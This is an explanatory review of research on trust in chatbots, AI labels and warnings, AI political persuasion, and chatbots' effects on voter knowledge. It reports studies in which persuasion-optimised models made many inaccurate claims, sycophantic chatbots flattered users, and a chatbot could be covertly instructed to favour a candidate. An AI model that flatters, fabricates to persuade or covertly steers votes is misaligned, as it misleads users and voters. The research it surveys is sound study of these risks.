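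*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) describes later studies that partly reconcile the two findings. Castelo and colleagues found that people's reactions depend on whether a task seems objective or subjective, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists subjective and emotional tasks among the causes of aversion. Longoni and colleagues found that people resist medical AI because they expect it to neglect what is unique about them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that specialists are often more averse to algorithms than other people are. A lay person estimating a number may therefore react in the opposite way to a doctor who has just seen a program misjudge a patient.

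A chatbot's wrong answer can also lower trust more than a right answer raises it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, participants rated their trust in the chatbot before and after learning whether its answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one.

A fall three times as large as the rise may look unfair to the chatbot, but it can be reasonable. Mistakes are more surprising than successes to someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time, so they should change that person's mind more. Suppose the user expects it to be right on a share m of questions and treats this expectation as an average of past answers, to which they add the new one. Then

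**fall after a mistake / rise after a success = m / (1 − m)**

which is 3 for someone who expects 75% accuracy. The size of the fall would be excessive for a chatbot that people had used for months, but these participants had seen only one of its answers. Whether they would be wrong to abandon the chatbot also depends on how accurate their alternative is.

People don't always stop relying on a chatbot that makes mistakes. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, most students followed an adviser on a question they were unsure about, even after seeing it get four questions in a row wrong.

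### The penalty for an AI label

People often trust a text less if they think AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggests that trust in an adviser's integrity suffers more than trust in its competence. Participants read identical advice, but some believed it came from a person and others believed it came from AI. Those who believed it came from a person rated the adviser about 0.6 points higher for competence and 1.1 points higher for integrity. The AI label did not significantly change how much the advice influenced participants.

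The penalty depends on the setting:

- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a news-style article with a probability sample of British adults. People thought the labelled article less accurate, but the label had few broader effects.
- *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.
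- In *Know Your Author* (2026), a label on short stories had almost no effect on average. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the labelled stories, while those who liked AI showed little or no penalty. One reader in seven couldn't remember the label.

In experiments that compare identical texts, the drop in trust caused by an AI label can't reflect the quality of the writing, but readers don't know that the texts are identical. If AI articles on a subject are less accurate than human ones on average, a reader with nothing else to go on is right to trust a labelled article less. The label makes readers trust an article too little only if it lowers their trust by more than the difference in accuracy justifies. The label matters less in conversations with a chatbot, where users usually already know they are dealing with AI.

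### Warnings and friction

A useful remedy lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. General warnings seldom do this because they don't identify which answers are wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) measured how comfortable people were relying on chatbots for health, compared with using a search engine. People who read explicit information about the risks generally became less comfortable than people who saw a generic disclaimer. Explaining how the technology produces errors made no significant difference. Lower comfort could lead people to reject good answers as well as bad ones.

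*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. A banner telling some of them that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and willingness to use it again by 0.15. That warning had no significant effect on how right people thought they were.

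The title is a little too firm, however. The results are compatible with the warning reducing people's sense of being right by up to about 0.19 standard deviations, as much as it reduced trust, though that would still be a small effect.

Researchers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions from an American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

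| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.55 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.64 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.57 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.61 |

Highlighting and implied answers mostly made people follow less of both kinds of advice. The reminder was the only remedy that significantly improved their choices, and it took almost no extra time. But it brought no significant improvement when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, and the researchers made so many comparisons that one success could be luck. People may also stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

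All three remedies made people rate the advice as less helpful. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and took more time. Implied answers took the longest, nearly doubling the relative time people spent on the advice in the jar task.

Everyone committed to an answer first, so the experiment can't show how much that step helps. But committing first isn't enough by itself, since people who then saw ordinary advice still switched to it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong. It also takes time and makes users attempt work they may have hoped to avoid.

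### Stating uncertainty

Stating uncertainty can help people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones only if the chatbot tends to express more doubt about the wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people got somewhat better at telling them apart when a chatbot's wording matched its internal confidence, but the wording did not help them answer the questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for numerical confidence scores, which brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people still couldn't tell right from wrong among answers with the same score.

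Percentages aren't necessarily a clearer way than words to express a chatbot's confidence. In interviews with eight people for *When Should I Trust This?*, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean how much of the answer was right or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", yet in the main experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust.

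Showing uncertainty in more detail can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, but no better at spotting errors. Another display, which showed uncertainty about relations, led people to open fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking for themselves.

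### Sources and track records

Of these remedies, showing sources has the best evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to an answer without an explanation made people agree with Theta more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But most real chatbots explain their answers, and when Theta did, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers only from 83% to 77%.

The benefit is modest partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they didn't. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, which a chatbot's links sometimes aren't.

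None of these experiments tested a track record by topic, such as a notice that a chatbot gets 95% of history questions and 65% of legal questions right. Arithmetic suggests that such a record could help. A user who asks equal numbers of each and adopts those figures as their confidence would have a discrimination score of about 0.73, compared with 0.5 for someone who expects 80% on both. The score within each subject would still be 0.5, because the record doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. But the user could use it to decide when to consult a lawyer, without having to check every answer.

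The closest experimental evidence is encouraging. Students in Jones and colleagues' study relied less on a bad adviser when they saw the correct answers, and participants in *When Should I Trust This?* changed their trust far more after learning whether an answer was right than after seeing any confidence signal or source. But both studies gave people feedback on answers they had just seen, and that may affect people more than a percentage in a table. Someone would also have to test each chatbot on every subject and repeat the tests whenever the company updated the model.

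### Who wants a chatbot that admits doubt?

Companies have a commercial reason to show sources, because users like them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare but correct answer raised people's rating of its justification from 2.6 to 4.5 out of 7. Companies have less reason to highlight uncertain words, which made advice seem less helpful, or to warn people about flattery, which made them less willing to return. If only one company did either, it could lose users to a more confident or agreeable competitor.

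A chatbot that admits doubt can keep more of a user's trust when the user later discovers a mistake. In *When Should I Trust This?*, trust fell slightly further after a wrong answer if the chatbot had sounded confident. One interviewee said that after a confident mistake he would be "very mad" and would probably not use AI again. But in ordinary use many people never learn that an answer was wrong. The commercial reward for admitting doubt is therefore weakest on questions that users can't check, where they most need to know about it.

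Hospitals and law firms have stronger reasons to want a chatbot that flags uncertain answers, because they may be held responsible for its mistakes. For the general public, Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and they suggest that regulators could require companies to test for it before releasing a model. If the regulator also set a limit on sycophancy for every company, companies could make their chatbots less flattering without losing users to competitors for doing so.

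## Does trusting a chatbot make people easier to persuade?

Trusting a chatbot makes people somewhat easier to persuade, but distrust only partly protects them. In experiments, warnings about a chatbot's motives reduced its effect on people's opinions by a quarter to a half. Telling people that they were talking to an AI made little difference in most studies. Trust may therefore matter most because it leads people to consult chatbots.

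A speaker can change someone's mind in two ways. A patient may believe that a mole is harmless simply because a dermatologist says so. Or the dermatologist may point out its even colour and regular border, reasons the patient may find convincing whoever gives them. The first way requires trust, and the second usually requires some too, because most arguments rest on facts that the listener can't check on the spot. If a chatbot argues against rent control by citing a study of one city, the user has to believe that the study exists and that the chatbot has described it correctly.

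As a rough model, suppose a chatbot makes n factual claims, the user believes a share t of them, and each claim the user believes moves their opinion by v points. Then

**change in opinion ≈ n × t × v**

Trust affects t. The model is too simple, since later claims probably add less than earlier ones. But it illustrates how a chatbot can partly make up for low trust by making more claims.

### Many facts, some of them false

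The number of claims a chatbot makes is very important to how persuasive it is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average.

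The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions. Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the first stage | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
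| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o, compared with its other instructions |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | +1.6 points | Higher, among models that had the same later training |

Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points, although some models were given the participant's age, gender, party and reasons for their view. Appeals to moral values and a technique called deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and asks about personal experience, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Facts worked best, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

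Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, they estimated that conversations would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. These conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That is six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

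The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model asked for more and more facts runs out of good ones and starts making false claims.

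The reason a claim is false hardly matters, though, to a user who can't tell that it is false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between people's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up and how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

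This later study compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders, without telling participants which they were talking to. The models beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against them.

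Participants also rated the slower models as more human-like. If persuasion depended mainly on whether people trusted humans more or less than machines, we would expect this difference to affect how persuasive the models were. The amount of information seems to have mattered far more than how human-like the models seemed, though the experiment changed both at once.

The evidence is less certain on whether conversation itself adds much. In the 2025 study, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues.

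### Choosing a president

People's views of presidential candidates are harder to move than their views on policy. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 US citizens talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. That is about four times the effect of the video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*.

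Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect across all voters at 2 to 3 points, rather than 3.9, because the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than existing supporters. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than personality, and when they gave specific evidence.

Lin and colleagues also ran experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and about 2,100 in Poland before the countries' 2025 elections. The effects there were larger than in the United States, according to Scientific American. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than 10 points. A few new facts could make more difference there because many voters had probably thought little about psychedelics, whereas most Americans already had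 a firm opinion of Trump.

The researchers told the models to stick to facts, but some of the models' claims were false. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims, so a voter who trusted both chatbots equally would have placed more unwarranted trust in the one supporting the right-leaning candidate.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation, about eight minutes in total. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

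In two experiments, the conversation with the AI lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than the control conversation did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In each case, people's belief fell by about a fifth. More than a quarter of the participants in the first experiment no longer thought their conspiracy theory more likely true than false. Researchers checked a sample of the AI's arguments and found 99% of them true, according to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

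The effect had not faded two months later, but the effect Lin and colleagues found had shrunk by two-thirds after one month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect on policy views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Perhaps this is because voters keep hearing arguments from the other side, while someone who has learned that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy is mistaken rarely has reason to reconsider it.

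Costello and colleagues also measured trust before the conversation, and people who trusted generative AI more changed their beliefs more. But even among those with minimal trust in it, the estimated effect was substantial, typically 9.8 points. Effects were also larger among people who trusted institutions more, which suggests that some people are readier to believe any source. If so, trust in AI would look more important than it is.

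Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, according to a 2026 study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the rough model above, trust makes a chatbot more persuasive about both true and false claims, so whether trust helps people depends on which claims the chatbot argues for.

### Telling people it is a human

If trust in AI specifically explained these results, people should react differently when they think the same arguments come from a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. All talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in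 the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between people told they were talking to an AI and those told it was an "expert".

The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

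Labels on written messages made little difference either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Those labelled as AI-written moved it about 1 point less than those labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and practically the same amount as those with no label.

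The result doesn't rule out the AI label reducing persuasion by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, nearly a third of the average effect. Older people did react worse to the AI label. The experiment dates from July 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, describes mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But they were only judging the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's opinions changed. People may judge an argument less persuasive because they think AI wrote it and still be influenced by it.

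The best evidence that labels can matter comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They expected people to be more open to an AI than to a human when discussing COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but found the opposite. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Those who thought they were talking to a human also saw their partner as more neutral.

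The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have affected the result. People who are hard to fool may also be hard to persuade, and nobody removed similar people from the AI group. But the excluded participants had similar starting beliefs and education to those who were kept, so the exclusions are less likely to explain the whole difference. Health may also be a subject on which people particularly want a human, or people may have become more suspicious of AI since the earlier studies.

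These experiments are also limited because they only compare trust in an AI with trust in a human. If people trust both equally, swapping the labels won't change how many people are persuaded, even if far fewer would be persuaded without that trust. Researchers have to lower people's trust to find out how much it matters.

### Suspicion of the chatbot's motives

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking to ChatGPT about one of these views, some participants read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed. Those given the strongest version of the warning also saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

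Participants who saw no warning moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more, and they moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. Most of the chatbot's effect remained, even though the warning gave them a partisan reason to reject everything they read.

A plainer warning had a larger effect in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued about housing or other political questions. Some participants first read that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present evidence selectively. Reading this warning roughly halved how much their opinions changed. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added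 no clear benefit.

The chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting position. When people with extreme ratings answer the same question again, their answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway, so some of the measured change probably wasn't persuasion. The warning couldn't have prevented that drift, so it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. But people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their mind.

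The warning had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning also lowered general trust, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. By contrast, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' warning about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. General trust therefore seems a poor guide to how easily a chatbot can persuade someone. People become harder to persuade when they suspect that the chatbot they are using has a motive to mislead them in that conversation.

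A common reason for trusting chatbots therefore looks risky. Participants in the Global Dialogues often said that a chatbot has no agenda, which is the belief the two warnings contradicted. Someone who thinks a chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong but has no agenda may be easier to persuade than someone who thinks it is accurate but partisan.

Suspicion of chatbots can also keep people from correcting mistaken beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued for the economists' consensus, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning would also weaken efforts to correct conspiracy theories. If it halved those effects too, the warning would make people harder to manipulate but also reduce how much they learn from chatbots that give accurate information.

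### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Trust may affect persuasion more by influencing whether people use chatbots than by changing how they respond during a conversation. A chatbot can't directly persuade people who never use it, but it may considerably change the views of people who use it despite distrusting it. Many non-users told Pew that distrust was one reason they didn't use chatbots, but people also use them for convenience, so not all use depends on trust.

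A simple estimate shows how much the number of users matters. Suppose that 13% of voters consult a chatbot about an election, that every one of these chatbots tries to persuade them to support the same candidate, and that each voter moves by the 3.9 points that Lin and colleagues found among likely Trump voters. The average shift across the whole electorate is

**0.13 × 3.9 ≈ 0.5 points on a 100-point scale**

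An advertisement a quarter as effective would produce the same average shift if about 52% of voters saw it. The half-point shift is in how people feel about the candidates, not in their share of the vote. A voter who moves from 20 to 24 on the scale still prefers the same candidate, so the effect on the election result depends on how many voters are close to the middle.

The estimate changes a good deal under other assumptions. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were:

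| Assumption | Average shift across all voters |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.51 points |
| Each user moves by 2 to 3 points, the overall American average | 0.26 to 0.39 points |
| Only a third of the effect remains by election day, a month later | 0.17 points |
| Three-quarters of users hear from one side and a quarter from the other | 0.25 points |
| Each user has one such conversation a month | 0.76 points |
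| Each user has one such conversation a week | 2.1 points |

The last two rows assume that every conversation adds another 3.9 points and that two-thirds of any effect fades each month. If a share k remains when the next conversation takes place, the effect just after a conversation builds up towards

**3.9 / (1 − k)**

The total approaches 5.9 points per user with monthly conversations, where k is 1/3, and 16 with weekly ones, where k is about 0.76. The weekly figure is probably too high, because the tenth conversation is unlikely to contain as many new arguments as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research, and it is perhaps the most important one for judging how much chatbots could influence an election.

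Chatbots that remember their users could also be more persuasive than the ones in these experiments. In the 2025 study, personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, which suggests that memory would do little to help them choose arguments. But a few facts about a stranger tell a chatbot much less than months of conversation would. The study also couldn't test whether people are more easily persuaded by a chatbot that has helped them many times before.

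Paying the participants probably made the effects look larger than they would be in ordinary life. Conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about government policy. However, participants in the 2025 study talked for an average of seven turns, even though they could have left after two and still been paid in full.

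Voters outside an experiment also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns, who may rebut the chatbot's arguments before election day. If both candidates' supporters use equally persuasive chatbots and reach equal numbers of voters, the average shift could be close to zero even if many voters change their minds.

Another difference works in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), whereas people who ask an ordinary chatbot about a candidate usually expect information. Most chatbots have no instructions to favour a candidate, but if someone secretly gave one such instructions, its users would lack the suspicion that halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

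## What does reliance on chatbots do to what voters know and believe?

In experiments, people who research political questions with a chatbot learn about as much as people who use a search engine. Switching from search to chatbots is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make voters much less informed. Researchers know far less about slower effects, such as many voters making the same mistake, growing too sure of their opinions or losing trust in institutions. People who distrust chatbots may also miss useful information.

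### How many voters ask chatbots about elections

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters online in the four days after the British general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks.

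The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". The survey question was broader, since someone who had asked a chatbot only about the war in Ukraine could also say yes. When another question listed chatbots among several sources of political information, 9% of respondents chose them, compared with 54% for television.

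Of the people who had asked chatbots about politics, 87% said the replies seemed accurate and 62% found them politically neutral. Only 13% of voters had asked, so those who found the replies accurate made up about 11% of all voters. The result is therefore compatible with the low trust in chatbots that pollsters find among the general public.

American estimates vary more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October, in which only 8% were using chatbots for election information. AP-NORC counted plans as well as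 actual use, and some of its respondents may have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results.

Most U.S. adults who used chatbots for election information wanted facts. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

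In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters say they use chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. One voter, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration, ChatGPT told him that it had found little detail on one Senate candidate's views and had not assumed that she shared her party's.

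Elections are only a small part of the politics people discuss with chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages in real conversations. Many of these messages were about taxes, courts or state services. A chatbot's mistake about a benefit claim could harm someone more than a mistake about a candidate, but surveys about elections would not detect it.

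### Candidates or chatbots?

Most surveys ask people to rate chatbots and politicians separately. A poll of 1,892 registered voters in May 2026 asked them to compare the two directly. Caucus AI (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reports these answers to a question about which gives more accurate information about political candidates:

| More accurate | Share of registered voters |
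|---|---|
| Information from the candidates themselves | 36% |
| Answers from AI tools | 14% |
| Both equally | 14% |
| Neither is accurate | 36% |

Candidates lead by 22 points, even though people generally think poorly of politicians. Trusting candidates more may be reasonable for some questions, since a candidate is the best source on what they promise to do. But they are a poor source on whether they kept their last promises, and the poll question covered both.

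In the same poll, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and Caucus AI suggests that this group could decide close races. However, only 9% of voters undecided between the parties said they were likely to use one, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans, so chatbots may be less likely to reach the voters who are easiest to win over. AI summaries in search results could reach more of the electorate, because 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates.

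### Chatbots compared with search engines

For their main experiment, Luettgau and colleagues recruited another 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 7. One false statement was that there is documented evidence of mobile networks spreading COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. The researchers randomly assigned 584 people to do this research with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, all now old, and 563 to use a search engine.

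Among both chatbot users and search users, agreement with true statements rose by about 0.1 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.1 to 0.2. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, two minutes faster than the search users. Chatbots can make errors and still match search in this way, since search results can mislead people too.

The researchers' conclusion that people learned "to the same extent" is slightly too strong. In their statistical model, doing research improved people's ability to separate true statements from false ones by 0.26 units. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 units in favour of chatbots, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the two methods are practically equal, the whole plausible range would have to fit inside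 those limits. It extends beyond both, so chatbots could still be noticeably worse or better than search.

Some of the test statements were also poor. One statement counted as true was that renewables provide 50% of UK energy. They provide about half of the country's electricity but far less of its total energy, so a participant who discovered this would have lost marks. Such mistakes make both methods look less useful and could hide a difference between them.

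In further experiments with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to flatter users or to persuade them of a political view. Neither instruction changed how well people separated true statements from false ones. This is consistent with the experiments in which chatbots changed people's political opinions, because these experiments mainly measured belief in facts, and the persuasive chatbot was told to use only true information.

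The comparison between chatbots and search is also becoming less clear-cut. Most chatbots can now search the web, and search engines show AI summaries.

### Finding an answer and remembering it

A chatbot can do better than a document that people find hard to read. In their paper *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 election and assigned each person one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could read the state's official voter guide, and the other half could question BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini and drew its answers from the same guide.

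BallotBot's users were 18% more accurate and 10% faster on questions about details deep in the guide, but did no better on questions that the guide's opening answered. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues found instead that AI made people much more overconfident, but their chatbot was almost always wrong. Whether a chatbot makes people overconfident probably depends a good deal on whether its answers are right.

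A week later, participants took a similar quiz without either source, and the two groups scored equally well. BallotBot had helped people find information but not remember more of it. Help finding information may be enough for someone who fills in a postal ballot at home with the chatbot open. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect of BallotBot on whether or how people voted.

Some evidence suggests that people learn less about a subject as a whole from chatbots. *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) describes experiments by Melumad and Yun in which 10,462 participants developed shallower knowledge from language models than from web searches. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's own experiment, 194 people used either GPT-5 mini or a search engine to research debates such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments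 they could list or how well they reasoned, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

Average results can also hide differences between groups. Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching with a chatbot can widen gender gaps in political knowledge.

### When voters share a source

Experiments on individuals can't show what happens when much of an electorate relies on the same few models. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues point out that even a weak bias in widely used models could shift the distribution of political beliefs. The 23 researchers, who come from universities, AI companies and nonprofits, fear biased answers, mass persuasion and misinformation, but they also hope that AI will check facts, give voters balanced information and help opponents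 find common ground. In one study they describe, people arguing about gun control accepted an AI's politer rewording of their messages about two-thirds of the time, and the quality of the conversation improved when they did.

A classic result about juries, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, shows why a shared source can be a problem even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

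**chance of a correct majority = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 98%**

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The majority is right much more often than its individual members because their separate mistakes mostly cancel out. If all 101 voters instead follow a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they are all right or wrong together, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. The group is then less accurate than before, even though each voter is more accurate.

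The damage begins well before everyone follows the chatbot:

| Voters who follow the chatbot | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 0 of 101 | 98% |
| 8 of 101 | 97% |
| 13 of 101 | 94% |
| 20 of 101 | 87% |
| 34 of 101 | 80% |
| All 101 | 80% |

In an electorate of millions, chance matters much less. If a share f of voters follows the chatbot and the chatbot is wrong, the others still produce a correct majority as long as

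**0.6 × (1 − f) > 0.5, so f < 1/6**

If independent voters were right only 52% of the time, the limit would fall from about 17% to 4%.

An obvious objection is that 98% is the wrong starting point because voters have never been independent. They watch the same television channels, read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. Suppose voters divide equally among five channels, each independently right 70% of the time. A majority of voters is then correct only if at least three channels are right, which happens 84% of the time. Replacing all five channels with the chatbot would lower this only to 80%, and a chatbot that was right 85% of the time would be an improvement.

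This reply is strong, but chatbots may share errors in ways that channels don't. Rival journalists can see and correct a newspaper's mistake, whereas usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer. Competing chatbots may also repeat the same error if they find the same web page. People who get an AI answer may be less likely to look for a second source. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that people who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked on links to other websites less often than people who didn't see one.

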